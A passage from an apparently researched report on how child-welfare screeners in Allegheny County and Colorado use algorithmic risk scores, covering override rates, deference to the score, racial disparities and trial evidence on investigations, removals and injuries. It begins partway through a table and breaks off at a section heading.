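| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Screen in |
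| 18–20 | All 16 or older | The number | None |
| 13–17 | Any | The number | None |
| 1–12 | At least one under 7 | The number | None |
| 1–12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Screen out |

Supervisors can override both defaults. The county said in 2024 that it had changed these policies over time, and it may have changed them again since. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page says that staff use the score alongside their own experience, but it gives no thresholds.

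Different children in a household can meet the two conditions for the high-risk label. A 17-year-old's score of 18 triggers it if a brother or sister is under 16. A household with any child under seven cannot receive the low-risk label, so the software never preselects closing its referral. For households with only older children, the low-risk label covers scores from 1 to 12 out of 20, and a screener who sees it cannot tell where in that range the household scored.

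Version 1 had only one default, which labeled a referral a "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more on the model that predicted removal. A supervisor could still close the referral after documenting the reasons. Version 2 added the low-risk default, which preselects closing the referral. Most research on how Allegheny's staff use the score uses data from Version 1, so it offers little evidence about the effects of the low-risk default.

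### How often supervisors override

Researchers have published several override rates for the old mandatory label. One comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which covers the tool's first 17 months.

| Study | Period | Cases counted | Screened out despite the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | August 2016 to May 2018 | Children whose corrected scores called for the label | 21% |
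| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 to December 2017 | Cases that displayed the label | 34% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | December 2016 to July 2018 | 1,494 referrals that displayed the label | 37% |

A software fault explains part of the spread. Staff saw the wrong score for some referrals during these years, and Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores. They also counted children instead of referrals, in a data set that the county later advised them to replace. The two higher figures are better estimates of what supervisors did when they saw the label, although these figures include referrals that should not have had it. In their 2018 study of the tool's early use, Chouldechova and colleagues put the override rate at about a quarter.

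For the present defaults, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said in 2024 that supervisors override them "regularly", but it gave no rate.

Staff may want to investigate a referral with a low score or close one with a high score. Cheng and colleagues observed one screener who wanted to investigate a referral with the low-risk label, which alleged that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The screener thought the allegation was serious, and someone had made a similar report before. Another screener wanted to close a referral that scored 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have served no purpose.

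### Team decisions in Colorado

Larimer County, where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, uses no default. Three or four teams meet each weekday morning, each with about five members and at least one supervisor. One member looks up records while another takes notes. After the team hears the full allegation read aloud, someone, usually the supervisor, looks up the score. The team then talks until it reaches a unanimous decision. Managers encouraged teams to use the tool but did not require it. The teams' notes include the score in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available, and this share was similar for high and low scores.

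The training warned staff against deciding on the score alone and gave examples in which state law would determine whether to investigate. A clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history and therefore a low score. A family with a long history should not face an investigation if the new allegation falls outside the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

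Douglas County, also in Colorado, holds similar meetings. When it introduced its tool, it told teams to discuss the referral and make an initial assessment before opening the score, then to consider the score in the final decision.

In these teams, a worker who wants to follow or reject the score has to persuade the others, whereas an Allegheny supervisor can make the decision alone. Cheng and colleagues found that Allegheny's supervisors and screeners often talk over uncertain referrals across their cubicles, but nothing requires them to.

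### Evidence that staff defer to the score

Critics of such tools worry that staff might follow a score despite evidence that it is wrong (automation bias) or dismiss a score that could have improved their decisions (algorithm aversion).

The AFST changed the decisions of Allegheny's staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. Staff sent about 45 percent of referrals for investigation in both periods, but after the launch they chose more of the highest-scoring referrals and fewer of the low- and moderate-scoring ones. Among referrals whose correct scores met the condition for the mandatory label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58 percent to 71 percent, with a jump in the month of the launch. If staff had always deferred to the tool, that share would have been much closer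 to 100 percent.

The software fault made a more direct test possible. When the system scored live referrals, some database queries wrongly returned zero for the model's inputs. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low. Screeners did not know about the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones in 11,802 referrals.

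Staff used more than the displayed score to decide which referrals to investigate. Among referrals that displayed a score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. Some referrals should have had the mandatory label but displayed a removal score more than 12 points too low. Staff screened these in about as often as referrals that did display the label. They were also less likely to follow the label when it was wrong, screening in 57 percent of the referrals that displayed it by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all that displayed it.

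The results of the investigations suggest that many of these choices were sound. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score from 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Staff could have produced these results without noticing any error. Screeners could open the family's records, which were correct, while the software was working from faulty copies. A screener who ignored the score and read the file would have made decisions that matched the correct score better than the displayed one. The study is therefore good evidence against blind deference, but weaker evidence that staff can catch a model's mistakes in general, because they would have had less to check the score against if the records themselves had been wrong.

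Staff also compensated more for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova compared referrals with the same displayed score, adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, but less than 4 points less likely when it was too high. The errors in the inflated scores may have been smaller, leaving less to correct. But the same pattern would appear if staff feared missing a child in danger, and they would then be less likely to correct an error that raised a family's score than one that lowered it.

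Cheng and colleagues treat the displayed scores as correct after December 2017, but Cheng and Chouldechova date the fault's repair to February 2019, when Version 2 was already in use.

Many of the screeners who coped with the fault had learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newcomers would be as independent. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this in 28,736 referrals that 76 screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the AFST, with 16 regular screeners who started later and 49 temporary staff.

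For senior screeners, each additional point on the score was associated with a 0.8 percentage point higher chance that the referral would be screened in, other recorded facts being equal. For newer regular screeners, the figure was 1.1 percentage points. From the bottom of the scale (1) to the top (20), the chance rises by about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for newer ones. Temporary staff did not differ measurably from senior screeners, so less experience does not simply bring more deference to the score. The researchers found no clear evidence that experience affected how well staff compensated for wrong scores.

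Senior screeners' referrals were also more likely to go to investigation at every score. The estimates imply a gap of almost 10 percentage points between senior and newer regular screeners at a score of 1, narrowing to about 4 points at a score of 20. Some of this gap may reflect differences in their cases, since supervisors said they sometimes gave more complex ones to experienced staff. The two groups differed only slightly in how closely they tracked the score, but that difference becomes more important as senior screeners leave and a growing share of staff have never done the job without a score.

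Interviews suggest why staff might go along with a score they doubt. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues studied Allegheny's screeners at work. According to a summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. The interviews cannot show how often the pressure to follow the tool changed a decision.

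The same screeners had received training from the county but did not know which data went into the score or how much each item counted. Some ran the tool again with slightly different details to see how the score would change, and one asked a researcher to explain the system. A screener who does not know that the score already reflects a family's past referrals may count those referrals again when reading the family's history.

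Some of what staff believe about the tool may also be out of date. In 2021 a screener told Cheng and colleagues that the AFST did not use the current allegation, even one describing a killing in front of the children. That was true of Version 1 but may not have been true of the version then in use. Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services and too low if they had little.

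In 2024 the county was planning a training module for new staff and feedback for screeners on when their overrides tended to improve or weaken decisions. This feedback could help them override more selectively, though staff who already feel pressure might take it as a reason to override less.

### Evidence that staff disregard it

Recordings from Douglas County offer the closest view of a score in use. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed word-for-word transcripts of 41 team meetings that covered 207 referrals. The county had randomly assigned which teams had access to the score. On average, a team spent about 12 minutes on a referral, including 3 on the family's history, 4.5 on the new report and just under 3 on its initial deliberation.

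Teams largely ignored scores in the middle of the range because they had to choose between investigating and closing, and those scores didn't support either. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the share of children with each score who later entered foster care, from less than 5 percent for scores below 9 to 35 percent for a score of 20. Workers could have used those rates to set a threshold, but they discussed only the score.

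Workers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, especially when these matched what they had already decided. The researchers found no instance of workers questioning a score that matched their decision. When a score did not match, workers usually explained it away by saying it gave too much weight to old events, exaggerated particular risks such as a parent's drinking, or missed something they knew about the family. One team closed a referral that scored 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them.

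Some of these explanations were reasonable, since the model did not use the new report. Others were guesses, as when workers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, although this model used no criminal records. Some workers admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know what the scores meant.

The researchers identified only two decisions that changed because of a score, both toward more scrutiny. In one, a team had planned to close a physical abuse referral that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's lacerations, and the team reconsidered. In the other, the team had planned to close a sexual abuse referral because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed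 investigating the two together.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and screening decisions across the transcripts, but their sample was too small to rule one out. Their estimate is compatible with a 10-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by more than half or raising them by about 80 percent. The transcripts are better evidence than this estimate because they record workers seeing a score that contradicted their decision and explaining why they would not change the decision.

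The study appeared in January 2026, but Douglas County recorded the meetings soon after introducing the tool, apparently before the pandemic moved them online. The county has since updated the model and screens in fewer referrals. Workers knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have affected how they talked about the tool. The findings describe how one county's staff treated a new tool, and their habits may have changed as they grew used to it.

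Screeners in Allegheny also show signs of judging cases independently of the score. They rated each case's long-term risk and immediate safety from 1 to 3, and Chouldechova and colleagues multiplied the two ratings for their 2018 study. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that decisions followed these ratings more closely than the AFST score. In the 2021 interviews, four screeners and a supervisor said that they did not treat the tool's recommendation as a starting point. One screener considered a family's score of 11 low but recommended an investigation because the caller alleged drug use, some of the children were young, one had a record of truancy and some had serious dental problems. The screener would have closed the referral if there had been only one or two of these concerns.

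Grimon and Mills analyzed the notes of Larimer's teams and found that access to the score changed what the teams discussed. It seems to have drawn their attention to matters the score did not capture, such as family structure and recent changes in a family's circumstances. But teams with the tool did not investigate more of the high-scoring children than teams without it. Larimer's teams saw the score before they deliberated, whereas the team in Douglas County saw it afterward, when it could do little except confirm or challenge an opinion the team had already formed. This may be one reason the score had so little visible influence in Douglas County.

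### Workers' decisions compared with the score alone

Cheng and colleagues compared the screening decisions Allegheny staff made from August 2016 to May 2018 with those the software would have made alone, under a hypothetical rule that screened in every child with a score of 15 or more and screened out the rest. The county has never used such a rule, but critics had worried that it might someday automate screening, perhaps to save money.

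The researchers first reported that the rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and White children screened in, compared with 9 points in actual decisions. In April 2022 the county told them that their data contained errors in how it identified children and recommended a different way of excluding cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with new county data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, which reduced the number of records from 51,750 to 35,697.

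| Corrected data | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the AFST | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the AFST | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Rule based on the score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held, since the gap was still much smaller when people decided than under the imaginary rule. In the original analysis this was true at every cutoff from 10 to 20, although the main cutoff of 15 produced one of the widest gaps. The corrected data show that the gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool. The benefit was therefore relative to an automatic system that nobody had adopted, and this simple before-and-after comparison shows little improvement on the decisions staff had made without a score.

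Screeners who chose referrals at random would have no racial gap, so a smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions. Stapleton and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child was removed within two years or referred again within two months, and a decision to close as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, staff were right for 50.4 percent and the score alone for 48.4 percent. The researchers concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate. Another problem with the measure is that an investigation can affect whether a child is later removed or referred again.

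The interviews with staff suggest how their decisions produced a smaller gap. Black families had more recorded contact with public services on average, and screeners discounted high scores they attributed to that contact. Five screeners also said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they paid no attention to race, and one supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". The explanation is plausible, but the interviews took place in 2021 and the decisions dated from 2016 to 2018, when staff used an earlier version of the tool. The researchers also showed participants statistics on racial disparities before asking for their views.

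### What a default changes

When the software sets a default, the supervisor no longer has to choose between investigating and closing a referral, but must take an additional step to disagree. Under Version 1, that step was documenting a reason, which left a record of the supervisor's disagreement if the child later came to harm. This may help explain the reluctance that screeners described to Kawakami and colleagues. Even in Douglas County, where there was no default, one team worried that the score might lead a supervisor to reverse the team's decision to close a referral.

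The share of referrals qualifying for the mandatory label that were investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. The default may have contributed to this rise, but its effect can't be isolated because the score and the label were introduced together. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) also reports a substantial rise in screening in for children with Version 2's high-risk label, but the county had changed other policies and practices at the same time.

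Cheng and Chouldechova come closer to separating the effect of the label from that of the score. After adjusting for other differences between cases, they found that staff were no more likely to investigate referrals with higher scores among those with the mandatory label. The label seems to have mattered more than the exact number, although scores in this group could range only from 18 to 20. They also estimated that in 2019, after the repair, each additional point was associated with a 1.9 percentage point higher chance of an investigation, compared with 1.2 percentage points before the repair, even after adjustment for the fault. More reliable scores could explain the increase, but so could Version 2's defaults, which were also in place by then.

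Any bias in the score also affects more decisions when the score sets a default than when staff are free to discount it. In the corrected Allegheny data, 32.5 percent of Black children had scores high enough for the mandatory label, compared with 20.8 percent of White children. Supervisors had to justify closing these children's referrals. Staff narrowed the racial gap partly by disagreeing with the score, and a default makes such disagreement harder.

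Grimon and Mills considered whether Larimer should have required an investigation above a certain score. No one had tested such a rule on the families in the trial, so they estimated its effects from the trial data. They concluded that teams who saw the score and could disagree with it probably did better than the rule would have, both at finding children who came to harm and at avoiding unequal scrutiny. Their estimates are for a strict requirement, whereas Allegheny lets supervisors override its defaults.

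Allegheny's two defaults carry different risks. An investigator can still correct a mistaken screen-in, but nobody reviews a mistaken screen-out. The override rates and the study of faulty scores come from the years when the software preselected only investigations, so they do not show how often supervisors catch a referral that the software wrongly marked for closing.

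## What hotline scores change for investigations, removals and injuries

Where investigators do not see the score, as in Allegheny County, it can affect removals only by changing which families the agency investigates. Two probabilities describe the path:

chance of removal = chance of investigation × chance of removal if investigated

During Grimon and Mills's trial in Larimer County, Colorado, teams sent about 30 percent of children for investigation, and 2.2 percent of all the children entered foster care. An investigated child therefore had about a 7.3 percent chance of removal (2.2 divided by 30). If the teams had investigated another 30 of every 1,000 children, and those children had faced the same chance, the number entering foster care would have risen from 22 to about 24 per 1,000.

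This estimate is rough because the average child appeared in more than two referrals during the trial, so some removals followed a later call. Only about 3 percent of investigated children entered foster care within 90 days. At that rate, the 30 extra investigations would lead to about one removal in that period.

The extra children would also differ from the average investigated child. Teams already investigate the referrals that worry them most, so the next 30 children would come from referrals they had been inclined to close. If each had a 2 percent chance of removal, the extra investigations would lead to fewer than one removal on average. But if a score led teams to families in serious danger whose callers had described something mild, the chance might be 20 percent, and the same 30 investigations would lead to an average of six. The removal rate among these additional cases is called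 the marginal rate, and it cannot be calculated from an agency's averages.

The formula also assumes that no child enters foster care without an investigation of the current referral, but figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues show that some do in Allegheny County. Staff screened in 44.4 percent of GPS referrals, and 9.2 percent of those led to the removal of at least one child within three months. Screened-in referrals that led to a removal were therefore 4.1 percent of all GPS referrals, but a removal followed 5.4 percent. The other 1.3 percentage points came from referrals that the county had closed without investigating, presumably because someone called again. About 2.4 percent of closed referrals were followed by a removal in this way. At these average rates, 30 more investigations per 1,000 referrals would add about two removals, because some of those families would have lost a child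 anyway.

An agency can also change the number of removals without investigating any more families, by choosing different ones.

### More investigations or different ones

In the Colorado trial, giving teams access to the score did not change the overall share of children investigated, but Grimon and Mills found signs that it changed which children the teams chose. Investigators recorded an injury that predated their visit in 6.0 percent of the children chosen without the score, and the share was about 5 percentage points higher among those chosen with it. Investigators did not receive the score, so they had no obvious reason to look harder for injuries in either group. When teams had seen the score, the children whose referrals they closed also did slightly better afterward, judging by hospital records.

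An earlier draft of the study reported that teams with the tool became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. The researchers later traced that result to 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool. Once they excluded those children, investigation rates barely varied with the score, whether or not teams had the tool.

In Allegheny, too, the AFST changed which referrals staff investigated more than it changed how many they investigated. The county contracted Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the first version. Their 2019 report used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before a change and checks whether later results depart from it. They had 17 months of data after the launch, which limited their power to detect effects. Rittenhouse and colleagues summarize the evaluation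 as suggesting that decisions to investigate became more accurate, especially for White children.

Rittenhouse and colleagues had data covering a longer period and counted two kinds of apparent mistake. One is a closed referral after which the child entered foster care within six months. The other is an investigation that seems to have been unnecessary, either because no removal followed or because the investigator substantiated no allegations.

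| Share of GPS referrals | White, before AFST | White, after | Black, before AFST | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, then a removal within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All the rates fell, and the researchers conclude that the tool improved decisions for both groups. The first row is the most persuasive, because a removal soon after a closed referral often means that screeners missed something. The second row is harder to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, an investigation that ends without a removal may have helped the family. These investigations also became more common among the highest-scoring referrals.

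The third row has a different problem. Among CPS referrals, the share with nothing substantiated rose from 79 to 88 percent for White children and from 76 to 87 percent for Black children. The researchers take this as reassurance that no general trend explains the improvement in GPS cases. But the tool did not affect CPS referrals, so a shift this large also means that the county's findings, or the calls it received, were changing for other reasons.

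Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States. From December 2021, screening teams could see the score in their morning sessions but not in the afternoon, because of a technical limitation. This created something like an experiment. There was no clear change in the overall share of children investigated. Teams that used the score investigated a smaller share of children with low and medium scores, by about 9 percentage points in the most fully adjusted model, although the statistical support for that estimate is weak. They investigated high-scoring children about as often as before. The effects faded over time, even though teams consulted the tool more.

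The screen in that county showed a colored band as well as a number. Children whose predicted risk fell just inside the red "very high" band were more likely to face an investigation than children with almost the same predicted risk just below it, in the orange band. Most of the other boundaries made no difference. The way a score is displayed can evidently influence a decision separately from the risk itself.

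The study's design is weaker than its stated method suggests. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, and the two sessions handled somewhat different allegations. The paper describes its method as a comparison of how each session changed after the launch, which would remove any constant difference between them, but its discussion of limitations states that unreliable time stamps made this impossible. The results therefore depend on statistical adjustment for the differences the county recorded. Supervisors also chose whether to open the score, and may have opened it for particular kinds of cases. Vaithianathan led the team that built the AFST, so the paper is not an outside evaluation, though its modest findings do little to promote such tools.

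Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran an earlier randomized trial, apparently the one in Douglas County. Grimon and Mills report that it found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic interrupted the trial. The trial also assigned the tool to teams one day at a time, so a family reported again could move from one group to the other. Because of these problems, the trial could not detect effects on children's later outcomes.

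### Injuries

The Colorado trial is the strongest evidence that a score can protect children. It included 4,681 children from 2,832 referrals. The software randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to the team or hidden, with half in each group. A family stayed in its group if another call came in.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which the agency does not control. They counted emergency room visits and inpatient stays starting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. The group without the tool had 166 injury-related visits per 1,000 children, and the group with it had 34 fewer, a difference of 21 percent.

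The size of that drop is uncertain. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 65 fewer visits per 1,000 children, or a reduction of 2 to 39 percent. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068).

The researchers put more weight on an index that averages six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, exposure to drugs or alcohol, and visits that better care might have prevented. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations worse than the others. All six components fell, but none was statistically significant on its own at the 5 percent level. The researchers chose the six components before the trial, but not the method of combining them, and other methods gave p-values from 0.045 to 0.10.

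Much of the benefit seems to have gone to a few children in serious trouble. Without the tool, 1.5 percent of children had an index in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, and with it that share was 60 percent lower. The researchers had not registered this test in advance, but the result is statistically stronger than the one for injuries.

Two checks support a real effect. Overall hospital use hardly changed, so parents had not stopped seeking care. In 11 percent of the cases assigned to the tool, the team tried to open the score but could not, and those children fared no better than the group without the tool. But the organization running the tool made a coding error that disrupted the random assignment, so the researchers had to drop 238 children whose assignment had been overwritten and adjust for the number of siblings. Eighty children in the group without the tool also had scores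 available at some point.

Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, but their trial was part of a research program led by its developers, whose center supplied the scores and the assignments. The hospital data came from elsewhere, which limits how much that connection could have affected the results.

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compares children whose scores fell just above and just below the threshold at which Allegheny's software preselects an investigation. The two groups should be much alike, except that children above the threshold are more likely to be investigated. In the two months after the referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive medical care, and the effects were similar across race, sex and age. The researchers attribute the improvement to the investigation itself, not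 to removals.

An investigation also made it more likely that a parent went to jail, a harm to the family that injury records do not include. The result applies to children near a high threshold and provides little evidence about the effects of investigating low-scoring families. The researchers include staff of the county's Department of Human Services, according to Independent Women's *Ignore progressives child welfare probes work* (2025), an opinion article that uses the study to criticize New York City for diverting cases away from investigation.

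### A comparison with the score alone

Every team in the Colorado trial made its own decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had still investigated 30 percent of children but had chosen those with the highest scores. They used children from the group without the tool, where they could compare selection by score with what staff had done.

| | The score would investigate | The score would close |
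|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done no worse without an investigation |
| Staff closed | Subtract an assumed benefit | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the upper right favors the software, because it treats every investigation that the software would have skipped as useless. For the lower left, nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped, so the researchers tried a range of benefits. If a child's actual index of harm was y, the assumed benefit was R and the lowest possible value was H, they set the new outcome at

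max(y − R, H)

The lower limit stops a child with no hospital visits from appearing to improve further.

Even with these concessions, staff who saw the score did slightly better than the score alone, if an investigation improves the index by less than one standard deviation. The difference was within the margin of error, so the comparison does not show that staff do better, but it also gives no reason to replace them with the software.

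The results on who would be investigated need fewer assumptions because they depend only on which children the rule selects. Choosing by score would have sent considerably more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than staff did without scores, with no larger reduction in harm for those groups.

The researchers did not estimate removals under the rule. The rule would probably have increased removals, because it selects the children with the highest predicted chance of entering foster care. The number of investigations would have stayed the same, but the investigated children would have been more likely to be removed.

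### The gap between Black and White children

Racial gaps can narrow while the total number of removals rises, falls or stays the same. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied the gap using 79,725 GPS referrals that Allegheny County received from January 2010 through September 2019. They left out families with an open case. They counted a referral as Black if it listed any Black child, and as White if it listed a White child and no Black children.

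Before the AFST, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about a Black child than one about a White child. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch. After adjusting for differences in allegations, children's ages and scores, the gap was 6.4 points before the launch and shrank by 3.1 points, or 48 percent. It shrank most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, most of which the software preselects for investigation. Across all scores, the gap dropped sharply in the launch year and then partly returned, but the reduction lasted among referrals with the highest scores.

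Racial gaps also varied less between individual screeners after the launch. Among 29 screeners who handled at least 20 referrals both before and after it, a few had very large gaps beforehand, and these extremes mostly disappeared.

In the corrected analysis by Stapleton and colleagues, the gap shrank by less than one point. Statistical adjustment cannot explain the disagreement with the 3.3-point figure, because both figures are simple before-and-after differences. The two studies covered different years, and one counted children while the other counted referrals.

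For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues used CPS referrals as a control group. An effect of the AFST should appear only in GPS referrals, but if the county had been reducing racial gaps for some other reason, the gap should have narrowed in both GPS and CPS referrals. The table shows the change in the share of referrals followed by a removal within three months, calculated from the simplest version of their model, which covers 2015 to 2019.

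| Change after the AFST, in percentage points | GPS referrals | CPS referrals |
|---|---|---|
| White | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Black | −1.4 | +0.3 |
| Black–White gap | −1.9 | −0.2 |

The gap narrowed by about 1.6 points more in GPS cases than in CPS cases. After adjusting for the year, season and details of the referral, the researchers estimated the effect at 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the earlier 3.5-point gap. The change was again concentrated among the highest scores.

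This estimate is less certain than the one for screening. Its 95 percent confidence interval ranges from a reduction of about 3.5 points to a slight increase, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Comparing Black and White GPS referrals without the CPS control gives a similar but much more precise estimate of 1.9 points, but that comparison cannot separate the AFST's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in 2016. The county had deleted CPS records from before 2015, so the control data cover only about 18 months before the launch. Those months may not have been typical, because Pennsylvania had just widened its definition of abuse and its duty to report.

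It is also unclear how a screening tool would produce this pattern. The researchers suggest that the AFST led to investigations of more White families at high risk of removal. That would explain why removals after closed referrals fell by 22 percent for White children and 11 percent for Black children. But in the table, the gap closes mainly because removals after referrals of Black children became less common. Removals of White children rose as much in CPS cases, where the tool had no role, as in GPS cases.

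Two of the study's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, are AFST developers who still work with the county and disclose interests in a data analytics company. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, a 2023 draft of the study also found smaller racial gaps in case openings. The published article, from July 2026, reports effects only on screening and removals.

The Colorado trial also suggests that access to the score narrows the racial gap in investigations, but it included only 170 Black children. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than others. Access to the score reduced that gap by 13 points, but the margin of error included no change. Among children with below-median scores, the reduction was 40 points and statistically significant, though some of the groups used for that estimate had as few as 23 children. Grimon and Mills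 found no significant result in the version of the test they had registered in advance, which used the full 1-to-20 score.

They have also withdrawn a stronger claim about health. Earlier drafts reported highly significant evidence that the tool reduced disparities in harm across race, ethnicity, sex and income. That result came from a statistical command that mishandled the variables. The current estimates still show smaller disparities for all four, but none of the reductions is statistically significant.

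### The total number of removals

The Colorado trial provides the only randomized estimate of a score's effect on removals, but it is too imprecise to show whether removals rise or fall. Among children whose teams lacked the tool, 3.5 percent entered foster care. This is higher than the 2.2 percent for the trial period, apparently because it includes later removals. With the tool, the share entering foster care was 0.27 percentage points higher (standard error 0.73), so the data are compatible with the tool cutting removals by a third or increasing them by half. The trial had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15 percent change.

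Grimon and Mills warn against treating this as evidence of no effect. They also point out that better-chosen investigations could increase or reduce removals, because investigators might find more children in danger or reach families early enough to prevent a removal.

Haim and Vaithianathan report that 0.36 percent of children (about 16) entered foster care within 75 days when teams used the score, compared with 0.13 percent (about 10) when they did not. By two years the rates were 2.1 and 1.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the tool may have directed attention to the most serious cases. But these comparisons are unadjusted, and teams may have opened the score more often when a case already looked serious.

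Critics claim that removals in Allegheny County spiked in 2017, the AFST's first full year, which would suggest that the tool was sending more children into foster care, whatever its effect on the racial gap. The county records that Rittenhouse and colleagues analyzed allow a partial check. After the launch, the share of GPS referrals followed by a removal within three months rose by 0.5 percentage points for White children and fell by 1.4 points for Black children. About half of referrals involved a Black child, so the overall rate fell by roughly half a point, from around 5 percent. The records therefore do not support a lasting rise in the chance that a GPS referral leads to a removal.

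Another version of the same analysis is more favorable to the critics. When the researchers adjusted for calendar year, the removal rate for White referrals was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher after the launch. Because each year is adjusted separately, that figure depends mainly on comparing the months of 2016 before and after the AFST began. Removals may well have increased around then. But over the whole period, removal rates for White children changed by almost the same amount in GPS and CPS referrals, so any increase they shared probably had a cause other than the AFST.

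These rates cannot confirm or refute the critics' claim, which is about the number of removals in a single year. That number can rise because more people call the hotline, even if each referral is no more likely to end in a removal. The rates are also averaged over more than three years after the launch, so they would not show a jump in 2017 followed by a decline. They also exclude removals from families whose cases were already open when the call came in.

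## The investigation, and scores used closer to removal

In Allegheny County, a caseworker who had no part in the screening carries out the investigation. The caseworker visits the home, interviews the child and the parents, and talks to people who know the family, such as teachers, doctors and relatives. Investigations in the United States averaged about 52 days in 2019, according to *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024).

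### Safety now and risk later

During the investigation, the caseworker assesses both safety, meaning whether the child is in danger now, and risk, meaning how likely the child is to come to harm over the following months or years. North Carolina trains its caseworkers to make both assessments and to consider the family's strengths and the people who could help protect the child, according to NCDHHS's *CPS Assessments Track Training*.

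The two assessments can have opposite results. A toddler found alone with a parent who has passed out is unsafe that evening, even if nobody has reported the family before. Another family may have six earlier referrals and a parent with a long history of drug use, but the caseworker may find the children fed, supervised and unhurt. Those children are at high risk but not in immediate danger. Immediate danger can justify removing a child the same day, while a high risk of later harm more often leads the agency to offer services or open a case. The AFST and similar models estimate risk over two years, so a caseworker cannot determine from even an accurate score whether a child can safely stay at home tonight.

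Many caseworkers already use a kind of risk score at this stage. California's version of Structured Decision Making, for example, includes a form that converts the caseworker's answers about the family into a risk level. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues that such forms have to be short, that they include subjective questions, and that they are easy to fill in wrongly. It also says agencies have almost never tested the forms on local families.

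The department cites a comparison from California, where researchers built a model closely based on Allegheny's. They compared the 7 percent of children the model ranked highest with a group of the same size that the form rated very high-risk.

| Later outcome | Highest-risk group by model | Highest-risk group by form |
|---|---|---|
| Foster care | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Three more referrals | 29.5% | 12.7% |
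| Substantiated allegation | 33.0% | 12.8% |

The model did better on all three outcomes. The study's lead author, Putnam-Hornstein, also helped develop the AFST. The comparison measures only how well each method predicts later events. A caseworker filling in a form can use information from the visit that a model limited to old records does not have.

At the end of the investigation, the caseworker recommends a finding and a next step, and a supervisor approves or changes the recommendation. In Pennsylvania, the consequences depend partly on the type of referral. A General Protective Services (GPS) investigation cannot put a parent on ChildLine, the state's child abuse registry, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019). It can still lead the county to open a case.

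### How the AFST could still influence an investigator

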